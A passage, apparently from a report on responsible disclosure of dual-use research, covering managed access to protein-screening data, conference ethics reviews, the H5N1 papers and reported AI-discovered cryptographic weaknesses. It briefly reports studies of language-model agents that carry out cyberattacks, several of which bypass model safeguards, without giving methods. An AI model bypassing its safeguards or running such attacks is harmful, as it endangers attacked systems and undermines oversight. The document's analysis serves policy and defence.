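3. The complete code, which other researchers might need in order to reproduce the results or build stronger screening.

Anyone who wants this material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. Alexanian said the authors had borrowed from how DNA companies screen their customers and had focused on reasons to reject an applicant. Most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should therefore get access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and invites them to reply if they disagree.

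The arrangement also provides for releasing the material when the risk subsides, and for handing the collection to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Most teams would overlook the need for this continuity, but a promise to consider requests is of little use once the responsible author has changed jobs. However, IBBIS is not fully independent. Microsoft led the study and pays for the programme, and an IBBIS staff member helped write the paper, so a scientist who suspects that the results are wrong has to ask an interested party for the data.

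A non-disclosure agreement also doesn't let IBBIS see what someone does with a file after receiving it. An owner has more control over a tool if they keep it on their own computers and give others access to it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes setting access according to each tool's risk level and checks on who the user is and whether their purpose is legitimate. It argues that managing access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tool.

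Outside experts mostly praised the study, and their reservations were more about the underlying weakness than the withheld data. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told WBHM that it was good to see people correcting known vulnerabilities, but asked which unknown ones would need correcting later. He also noted that nobody had made the proteins to see whether they worked, though he accepted that treaties on biological weapons might forbid the experiment. David Relman of Stanford University called the work laudable but thought it "leaves us dangling", with no clear idea of how to get ahead of such a fast-moving technology. The strongest objections to secrecy came from people the team had consulted, some of whom argued that nobody can build defences without sharing the information.

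James Diggans, another co-author, gave a more reassuring figure, saying that his company, Twist Bioscience, has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. If so few people attempt this kind of misuse, publishing everything might have caused no attack. The reasons for restriction are that a single successful attack could do great harm and that most readers lose very little when a sensitive dataset is available only on request.

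The same group used the arrangement again in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which tested the updated software under harder conditions. They published the overall performance of each tool, identified the providers only by number, and deposited the supplementary data with IBBIS. They also cite a laboratory study with harmless proteins that partly answers Casadevall's question. The study suggests that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the updated software. When an experiment is too dangerous to run, a safe substitute can therefore still inform the decision about what to disclose.

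### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, a team tests whether existing voice-cloning software can get past the products that banks use to recognise customers on the phone. The team clones the voices of consenting volunteers and makes the same number of attempts against each of five products. On average, the products accept the cloned voices 30% of the time. The team also builds a detector that catches most of the clones.

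| Part of the result | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that cloned voices often pass | Public | Banks, customers and regulators need the warning, and it contains no instructions |
| Average acceptance rate | Public | It shows how serious the problem is without identifying a target |
| Number of volunteers, attempts and scoring rules | Public | Readers need them to judge the evidence |
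| Acceptance rate for each product | Affected defenders | Each maker and its client banks can act on it, but a public ranking would tell fraudsters where to start |
| Adjustments that made clones more likely to pass | Affected defenders | The makers need them to reproduce the failure, and they would help a fraudster most |
| Recordings of the cloned voices | Vetted researchers | Other teams can use them to test detectors, and the volunteers agreed only to research |
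| Code that runs the tests | Vetted researchers | They need it to repeat the study, but it would also automate an attack |
| Models tuned to the volunteers' voices | Nobody | Nobody needs them after the study, and they could impersonate real people, so the team deletes them |
| Short misuse statement | Public | It explains the danger and what the team withheld |
| Full misuse analysis | Nobody outside the review | It combines all the other parts, and each maker already has the details it needs |
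| Advice to add a second identity check | Public | It works even if fraudsters know about it |
| Trained detector | Affected defenders | A fraudster with a copy could practise until the clones passed |

Two of these assignments are debatable. Researchers outside the banks might find faults in the detector that its users would miss, so the team could let vetted researchers submit recordings to it without giving them a copy. Whether to publish the rates for individual products is a harder question. Customers have an interest in knowing that their bank relies on a weak check, and a maker that expects permanent secrecy has little reason to fix its product quickly. The team could give the makers a deadline, after which it would publish the names of the products with their rates before and after any repair. If one maker did nothing, the team would have to choose between protecting that maker's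 customers from fraudsters and telling them that they were at risk.

The team also has to check what people could work out by combining the public parts. Suppose the paper names all five products but gives only the average rate at which they accepted cloned voices, 30%. Four of the makers then voluntarily publish their own rates of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The five rates must add up to 5 × 30 = 150, and these four add up to 90, so the fifth product accepted cloned voices 60% of the time. Anyone can now identify the weakest product, although neither the team nor that product's maker disclosed its rate. Leaving out the product names, or giving a broad range instead of the exact average, would have prevented this.

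A test can catch many such mistakes. The team asks a colleague who has not seen the withheld parts to recover them from the public version, with the help of a capable AI agent. The test may produce sensitive material, so the colleague should work somewhere secure. If the colleague recovers the withheld adjustments in an afternoon, the team has to cut more from the public version or accept that withholding them will achieve very little.

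The assignments should change as circumstances do. Once the makers have repaired their products, the team can publish the old acceptance rates, which are then mostly of historical interest. If another group publishes equivalent test code, restricting the team's own code only inconveniences honest researchers. But if a new cloning tool makes the old adjustments work against the repaired products, the team may need to warn the makers again and postpone any planned releases.

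## Review by conferences and journals

Conferences and journals can refuse a paper even if a laboratory has overruled its own reviewers. Researchers still need formal publications for jobs, grants and tenure, so a condition of publication also reaches people who would never hold a voluntary review. Partnership on AI directed two of its six recommendations to publishers. It recommended that ordinary peer reviewers judge how seriously authors have thought about consequences, and that a separate panel decide what to do about dangerous papers.

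### Separating the discussion from the risk

In this design, peer reviewers look at the breadth, depth, relevance and citations of the authors' discussion, and a thin discussion counts against the paper. If a paper poses a significant risk but is otherwise good enough to accept, a panel of experts from several disciplines, rather than the peer reviewers, decides whether it is too dangerous to publish. The panel looks for a way to publish the work, for example by redacting parts of it, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. It can also delay or refuse publication.

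One reason for the split is that a machine-learning reviewer can tell whether the tests of a voice cloner are sound but may know nothing about bank fraud. The split also avoids discouraging authors from describing risks. Suppose two teams submit equally dangerous voice cloners, and one describes the risk of fraud thoroughly while the other writes a single vague sentence. If reviewers reject papers because of the risks they describe, only the frank team loses its publication, and both teams will be vague the following year. With the split, the frank team gets credit for its discussion, and the panel judges both cloners by what they can do.

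This only works if the panel has other sources of information, because somebody other than the authors has to notice the danger in the vague team's paper. Partnership on AI warned publishers against treating authors' accounts of the risks as complete or basing the decision on them alone. It also expected that some companies might draw attention to minor issues and away from risks in their main business.

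Partnership on AI's advice that larger advances deserve fuller discussion could also tempt authors to understate their contribution. The white paper acknowledges this, but conferences reward novelty, so an author who plays down an advance throughout the paper risks rejection. Authors seem more likely to claim a large advance in the abstract and a small one in the impact statement, which a peer reviewer who reads both can catch.

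The split reduces the penalty for candour but doesn't remove it. A frank discussion may still prompt a reviewer to refer the paper to the panel, and a competitor may publish during the delay. A conference could avoid this by sending every paper on certain subjects to the panel, whatever its authors wrote.

### NeurIPS and other AI conferences

NeurIPS introduced a pilot ethics review in 2020, the year it required broader impact statements. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and social impact, and expanded the review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how ordinary reviewers could flag a paper by ticking a box, after which two ethics reviewers advised on it. NeurIPS had recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning.

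Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The most common category, inappropriate applications and impact, was also the closest to misuse and applied to 52 papers. The others ranged from privacy to copyright and plagiarism. Ethics reviewers usually asked authors to discuss an issue more fully, and sometimes recommended limits on access to the data or code. The organisers accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight teams made the required changes. They rejected one paper in the main programme on ethical grounds, because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

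Flags for ethics review were unreliable. As an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. That is more than the roughly 0.6 matches expected by chance (23 × 22 ÷ 882), but whether a paper received an ethics review still depended heavily on who read it. Ethics reviewers also disagreed. When two of them reviewed the same flagged paper, they split on whether it raised an ethical issue in about 26% of cases, and both found no issue in about 35%.

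Reviewers also missed papers on generating faces and voices. The organisers found these late in the process by searching the submissions for keywords, and Bengio and colleagues recommended that future conferences run such searches systematically. The searches would also help when authors hide risks, because a keyword search can find a paper on voice cloning even if its authors never mention fraud.

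Only 16% of flagged papers were accepted, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, so the gap doesn't prove that the flag itself hurt a paper's chances. An author who saw those figures might still try to avoid being flagged.

In 2023 NeurIPS reviewers flagged 395 of 12,345 papers (3.2%) in the main programme on ethical grounds, citing inappropriate applications and impact for 76 of them. NeurIPS (2023) reported that the overall share of papers flagged, including those on datasets, had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77% in a year, and took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The fall could also mean that reviewers were missing more problems, which is hard to rule out given the 2021 experiment.

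The rules for 2026 keep the ethics review advisory. According to NeurIPS (2026), the main programme committee alone decides which papers to accept, and it considers the conference's Code of Ethics as well as technical merit. Ethics reviewers each take up to five papers, mostly ones the committee has flagged, comment on risks and harms, and suggest ways to reduce them. In rare cases the committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the code. NeurIPS therefore lacks the separate decision that Partnership on AI wanted, since the people who judge a paper's merit also decide what to do about its risks.

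NeurIPS protects the privacy of the exchange between authors and ethics reviewers. It doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors can choose whether to publish the ethics review. An ethics reviewer can therefore ask a pointed question about misuse without the public seeing it. However, any discussion of misuse in the paper itself is published with the rest of the paper.

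The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asks authors to include an impact statement in their papers, but its template lets them use the ready-made sentence quoted earlier, which gives reviewers nothing to judge.

Other AI venues try to filter out weak flags. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, the programme chairs confirm a reviewer's concern and may then assign more reviewers with relevant expertise. ACL Rolling Review is a shared review system for language processing research. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers to justify each flag and warn that too many flags could delay valuable research. These filters save time, but a reviewer with only a vague worry may decide not to raise it.

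### USENIX Security and its changing rules

Security researchers routinely publish attacks, and their conferences have gone further than most in writing ethics rules. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, draws on 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviews with 20 researchers. Three of the four conferences now have a research ethics committee. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and question the authors through the submission system. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide.

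Interviewees linked the creation of these committees partly to a 2021 controversy over researchers who deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux project without its consent. That dispute was about how the researchers conducted their study, not how others might use the results. A committee set up in response to such a case may be better at spotting mistreatment of participants than at foreseeing misuse.

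USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for its 2025 conference. According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. This figure mostly reflects how many authors overlooked a new rule, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous papers the conference stopped.

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) kept the requirement for the 2026 conference. Authors had to add a section of up to one page identifying everyone the research or its publication might affect. They had to list the harms, including any they had not reduced, and justify their decisions to do the research and to publish it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if this section was missing or inadequate. Authors who had found a security flaw also had to report it to those responsible before submitting, unless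 they had a convincing ethical reason to wait. The guidelines warned against deciding first and then looking for an argument to support the decision.

In July 2026 USENIX stopped requiring an ethics appendix, though its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 conference strongly encourages one. USENIX expects little ethical analysis of work that uses established methods, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on new or substantial risks. Reviewers still evaluate the ethics of every submission and its implications, and can ask authors for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

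USENIX gives no reason for the change, but some interviewees in Hantke and colleagues' study had warned that too much regulation would lead to mere compliance, such as authors asking a language model to write the section. Concentrating on risky papers makes sense if reviewers can recognise them without the authors' help, but the experiment at NeurIPS suggests that they often can't.

USENIX allows authors to submit some sensitive material in confidence. For 2026 it expected them to share code, data and other materials when they submitted the paper, but accepted certain reasons for withholding them, such as preventing an attack from being used before defences are in place. USENIX warned that it would reject papers it had already accepted if their authors withheld material without a satisfactory reason. For 2027 it asks authors to let reviewers see such material if at all possible, even if it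 will never be public. Reviewers have to treat it as confidentially as the paper.

Partnership on AI has observed that it is hard to tell whether a company is withholding code for safety or to protect its commercial interests. A reviewer who can examine the code is much better able to judge.

The 2027 call has no equivalent arrangement for a misuse discussion. A team could probably put its full analysis in an optional appendix and remove it before publication, because USENIX sets no limit on appendices at submission but allows only 20 pages in the final version, but reviewers don't have to read optional appendices. A conference would need a separate confidential file, and someone assigned to read it, to adopt the white paper's remedy of giving reviewers a full discussion and the public a redacted one.

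### What authors report

The short impact statements from NeurIPS 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, because authors were writing them for the first time. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien, is a more recent test on a subject where misuse is hard to overlook. It is the review, mentioned earlier, of 54 papers on AI agents that researchers build to test the security of computer networks by carrying out cyberattacks.

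Happe and Cito searched a large index of academic literature in June 2026 and found 215 candidate papers, 35 of which met their criteria. They added 19 preprints by searching later work that cited two early, much-cited papers from this group. Every paper had to present a working system, based on a language model, that carried out attacks, and report experiments with it. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only generate attack code.

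Happe and Cito assessed each of the 54 papers on 11 points, taken mainly from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models scored them again from the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 54 | Share |
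|---|---|---|
| A measure to protect the experiment, such as an isolated test network | 49 | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse (dual use) | 31 | 57% |
| Both benefits and harms | 24 | 44% |
| A separate ethics section | 20 | 37% |
| Advice for defenders, including general advice | 17 | 31% |
| At least one concrete countermeasure | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 4 | 7% |

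Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 24 (77%) reported no concrete countermeasure, defined as reporting a newly found weakness to those responsible, restricting access to the system for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Fifteen of the 31 (48%) reported no countermeasure at all, not even general advice such as keeping systems secure. Researchers took much more care to keep their agents contained in the laboratory than to help people whom others might attack with them.

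Half of the papers came with public code or printed the prompts that directed the attacks. Of these, 70% mentioned dual use, compared with 44% of the rest. Many teams released their work despite recognising the danger, although a team that publishes its code may also feel more obliged to discuss the risk.

Nine papers described bypassing a language model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model. Only two acknowledged that better models would make their system more dangerous as well as more useful. The others' omission is serious because anyone can improve such a system by connecting it to a newer model.

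These figures cover only what researchers reported. A team may have privately warned a company, or withheld its code because of the risk, without mentioning it. Happe and Cito therefore describe a missing safeguard as a gap in reporting, not as misconduct. Their very generous upper limit is 38 papers (70%) with some countermeasure, which assumes that every team that didn't release its code was trying to prevent misuse and also counts general advice. The true share is probably between 15% and 70%, which is too wide a range to judge how careless the field is.

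The scoring also has no category for some good decisions that teams report, such as leaving a dangerous ability out of a system. Guan and colleagues did this when they gave their worm no tools for hiding. The most useful result of an early review could therefore go uncounted. Some papers may also have needed little new advice because their agents used known attacks, and ordinary precautions help against those. Five of the 54 papers came from Happe and Cito's own group. They identified these papers in their results, but the overlap is still a reason to want an independent check.

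The study also cannot show whether the conferences' rules work, since most of the papers were written before the 2026 rules took effect. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them just by describing harms. They want conferences to ask authors what concrete steps prevent the harm and what remaining harm they accept.

Asking authors about countermeasures is also less likely to produce a roadmap for misuse. An attacker learns much less from a statement that only approved researchers can have the code than from a detailed account of whom the code could hurt. Some countermeasures reveal a weakness, so authors would still have to describe those in general terms, but conferences could get better answers without asking for longer lists of harms.

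### Why publishers' reviews come late

A team has usually finished its work by the time a conference receives the paper. In 2026, NeurIPS ran ordinary reviews from 29 May to 25 June and began its main ethics review on 6 July (NeurIPS, 2026). An ethics reviewer could still ask for a warning or a limit on the code, but it was too late to ask for a safer experiment.

The paper may also already be public. USENIX lets authors post a preprint and give talks about their work during the review. In the first round for its 2027 conference, papers were due on 25 August 2026 and decisions on 3 December, so a preprint posted on the day of submission would have been online for 100 days before the decision. If reviewers then asked for a redaction, it would apply only to the official version, and anyone could compare the two versions to find out what the reviewers considered dangerous.

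Some work never reaches a publisher, so no conference can ask the researchers to hold anything back. In Happe and Cito's study, 68% of the 19 preprints came with code or attack prompts, compared with 40% of the 35 papers from the index. The preprints also discussed ethics more often, so researchers who bypass peer review aren't necessarily less thoughtful. With so few papers, either difference could be due to chance.

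A paper's claims can also spread before a publisher has decided whether to publish it. In May 2020 a university press release announced that Springer would soon publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The following month, a large group of researchers protested in an open letter. Springer replied that it had only been considering the paper for a conference series and had rejected it.

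*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, which makes it harder to find enough reviewers. In 2021, Partnership on AI had already described peer review as overstretched, because researchers gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. It suggested a shared database of experts from AI, ethics and other fields, but noted that people outside universities and laboratories might have no employer to pay them for reviewing.

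A conference can probably find enough people to assess the papers it flags, though not necessarily people who understand fraud or biology. If NeurIPS reviewers flagged 3.2% of 21,575 submissions, the rate in the main programme in 2023, about 690 papers would need ethics review. With two reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer, that would take about 276 ethics reviewers, fewer than the 396 who volunteered in 2023. Examining every submission this way would take 8,630, so a conference can't have specialists look for the papers that ordinary reviewers miss.

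An automatic search would take much less work and could start before the papers arrive. USENIX already makes authors register a title and a tentative abstract a week before the deadline. A conference could search these for subjects such as voice cloning and ask the teams concerned to postpone their preprints until a specialist has read the paper. Teams would have to agree to wait, and the request would come too late for any that had already posted their work.

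## Review by outside experts and governments

Research teams sometimes need outside help with decisions about publication long before they submit a paper to a conference. A team may lack the knowledge to judge the harm, such as how a virus spreads or what a hostile government can already do. Or it may understand the harm but have to wait while other people repair or replace whatever the result puts at risk. The protein-screening team needed outsiders both to help judge the danger and to patch the software.

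Independent experts can offer a technical opinion that the public may trust more than the research team's own. A government can also draw on secret intelligence, warn a whole industry at once and sometimes forbid publication. But experts may depend on the team for access to the research, and a government may have its own uses for a dangerous result.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011–2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations health authorities should watch for. Fouchier's team submitted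 its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for an opinion. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, but the teams and journals held the papers back. The editor of *Science* made the journal's cooperation conditional on a system for giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

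No system existed for sharing the redacted details only with people entitled to see them, and officials could not create one in time. They would have had to decide who in dozens of countries was entitled to the details and find a lawful way to share them. In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu researchers and health officials, concluded that full publication after a delay would be better than publishing a redacted version.

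The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal doesn't prove that the board was wrong the first time. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and members had received new information about the risks and benefits. Private sharing, the alternative they had recommended, had also proved unworkable. But Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained that the organisers had arranged the second meeting in a way that favoured publication. The advice therefore depended on who briefed the board as well as on what the papers contained.

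The board also began its review late, after the viruses had been created and Fouchier had described the work at a conference. By then, its members could only decide what to do about two manuscripts.

The Dutch government had more power than the American board. It treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export that required a licence. Fouchier disputed this but applied for the licence, and received it in April 2012.

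### Anthropic's lattice results

A more recent case began on 16 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers a collection of mathematical results about post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. None exists yet, but governments and companies have already begun to replace the vulnerable systems.

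Rumours spread before Anthropic published anything. By 28 November, *The Guardian* was reporting talk of major cryptographic discoveries at leading AI laboratories. One rumour was that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which could expose the private keys of RSA, a widely used encryption method. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific evidence of a practical threat.

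The next day, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported the creation of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members came from companies, universities and research institutions in the United States, Europe and Asia, and served in a personal capacity. They offered to review advances in code-breaking and advise on disclosure. The group did not explain on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

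The group's launch may well have encouraged the rumours it was meant to deal with. The website listed a "forthcoming" statement, which suggested that the group had something to assess. Steve Weis, who announced the group on social media, worked at Anthropic and had to add that the group was independent of the company and that the post wasn't a deliberate hint.

On 30 November Anthropic published its papers, and the group published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies, roughly, on the difficulty of finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, which is easy with a good description of the grid and extremely hard with a bad one. The owner of a key publishes the bad description and keeps the good one secret.

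A structured lattice is a grid built from repeating blocks, which make encryption more efficient but may give an attacker a pattern to exploit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based two of its post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on structured lattices. Anthropic found a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain problems on these lattices.

The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows slowly as the blocks get larger. If the number of blocks stays the same, the attack takes about n^(c × log n) steps, where n is the size of a block and c is a constant. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial time. It grows much more slowly than exponential time, in which adding a fixed amount to n multiplies the number of steps. But an attack with slow growth can still take too many steps to be useful at the sizes people actually use. In this illustration,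 with invented constants, an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a newer one takes n^(16 × log₂ n).

| Block size n | Older attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,024 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^512 steps | 2^1,600 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^2,304 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 steps | 2^3,136 steps |

The newer attack outperforms the older one only when the blocks are larger than 4,096. The NIST standards keep the block size at 256 and increase security by using more blocks, which also increases the computation Anthropic's attack needs. With help from AI models, CIRG optimised the attack and estimated that it would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, but they are still far beyond practical reach.

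The papers therefore gave attackers no immediate capability, while other researchers gained a result to test and improve. Publication still carried some risk, because CIRG expected better versions of the attack soon and did not know whether they would ever threaten real systems. The group asked researchers to investigate this, and recommended that users choose the highest security level they could support and make their systems easy to change. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

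The outside review was useful even though the group didn't recommend withholding anything. A reader who learned only that AI had found an attack on post-quantum encryption might have delayed switching to it. CIRG warned against this because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. By publishing on the same day as Anthropic, the reviewers gave readers this warning before a misunderstanding could become established.

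The group also asked AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted attack, what attacks they had tried, and how much effort they had put in. Evidence of failed attacks helps defenders choose which systems to use. Anthropic had reported some of this, saying it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack with an ordinary computer on mainstream lattice systems of either kind.

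### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Two days later, on 2 December, the US government warned of a different problem: American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The joint statement came from the White House's cybersecurity office (ONCD), the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. They did not name the affected cryptography or describe the discoveries.

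On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

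| | Lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | Post-quantum encryption based on structured lattices | Some encryption now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Practical danger | Attack far too expensive to carry out | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies, but no public estimate of the cost |
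| Who assessed them | Outside cryptographers and NIST | The companies and the US government |
| What the public received | The papers and an independent assessment | A warning and advice to replace older encryption |
| Likely reason for the decision (inferred) | Other researchers can test the attack while it is harmless | Publication could help attackers before systems change |

Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of their reasons. They test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also pointed out that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They offered that last point as a reason for doing the research, but it is also the most natural explanation for publishing the lattice attack.

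They did not explain why they were keeping the methods secret, but the reason is fairly clear. Organisations can switch to post-quantum encryption without knowing how the attack works, so the method would be more useful to an attacker than to most defenders. Replacing encryption across the internet will take much longer than patching one program. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, do not expect to finish changing their own systems until the first half of 2027.

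It is harder to explain why they withheld the dates, and both explanations here are guesses. The dates might reveal which generation of models made the discoveries, and so how soon a competitor could repeat them. The dates might also reveal how long the companies and the government had known before warning anyone.

Replacing the encryption will not remove all of the danger, because somebody who recorded encrypted messages before the change could still decrypt them with a published method. The companies may therefore have reason to withhold some details even after most systems have moved, at least while old messages remain sensitive. The case for withholding them is weaker because two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that a third group will.

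### What the public could work out

Attackers could learn from the official warning that some encryption in use has an undiscovered weakness and that an AI model can find it. This is an attention hazard, but the agencies could hardly have persuaded thousands of organisations to act without it. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare", and its rarity was also a sign that the discoveries mattered. Eight large technology companies supported the government's call on the same day.

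The advice that came with the warning revealed more. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA had told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Anybody could read the list and ask what the methods had in common. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the resulting guesses. Valsorda, the former head of Go's security team, inferred that the secret might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption, without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

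Other well-informed people disagreed with each other. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice. None of this confirms which systems are weak, and guessing the target does not provide a working attack. But within days, people knew that a weakness existed, and only its location and how to exploit it were still secret.

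The lack of detail also harmed defenders. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described fears online that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from exposure. Many people confused the secret discoveries with the lattice papers. Soghoian worried that panic would lead organisations to replace their encryption without enough planning or testing, which costs more and can take important systems offline.

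A government in this position might do better to publish guidance that doesn't point to the weakness, for example by telling everyone to replace all the older methods, starting with those that protect the most sensitive data. Some organisations would then do unnecessary work. The government would also have to state plainly what is not at risk, since silence on that point caused much of the alarm. The companies did part of this on 5 December, when they distinguished the secret weaknesses from the lattice results, but by then people had been speculating for days.

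Independent cryptographers in the review group examined the lattice attack, estimated the resources it would require and endorsed practical advice. Nobody outside the companies and the government has published a similar assessment of the withheld weaknesses. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about them had to promise secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. The more dangerous discovery has therefore received less public scrutiny. To narrow that gap without revealing a method, reviewers could say whether they agree that there is no immediate threat and how confident they are.

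### The dispute over government control

Reports soon followed that the US government had tried to restrict the research as well as its publication. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, described private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

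Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The sources also described possible rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, the NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

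The NSA has disputed reports that it asked companies to pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026). The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI mentions new safeguards on their models and consultation with the government about disclosure, but no pause. Officials may have made an informal request that the agency doesn't regard as slowing AI, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

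There is a reasonable case for involving the government. If the companies kept searching for weaknesses, they would accumulate attacks that somebody could steal. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared theft by China in particular, and argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the strongest models and deal with an encryption crisis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". A private company also can't order government departments to change their encryption.

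The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts much of this and supports closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. She considers responsible disclosure essential for discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to assess them and respond. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing research, which she opposes. She argues that modern cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades openly attacking it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

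Goldwasser has won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for work on the foundations of the field. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it. Most such systems rely on lattices, so her company benefits if customers trust lattices and cryptographic research continues. This is a reason to check her claims about lattices against other assessments. CIRG reached much the same conclusions about Anthropic's attack, and her argument about research doesn't depend on lattices.

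Her argument and the officials' fear concern different dangers. A pause reduces what a thief could take from an American laboratory, but it doesn't stop a foreign laboratory from making the same discovery. Which danger is greater depends on how good the companies' security is and how far behind their rivals are. According to one of Reuters' sources in Geo News, the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could use up most of the time that defenders had gained.

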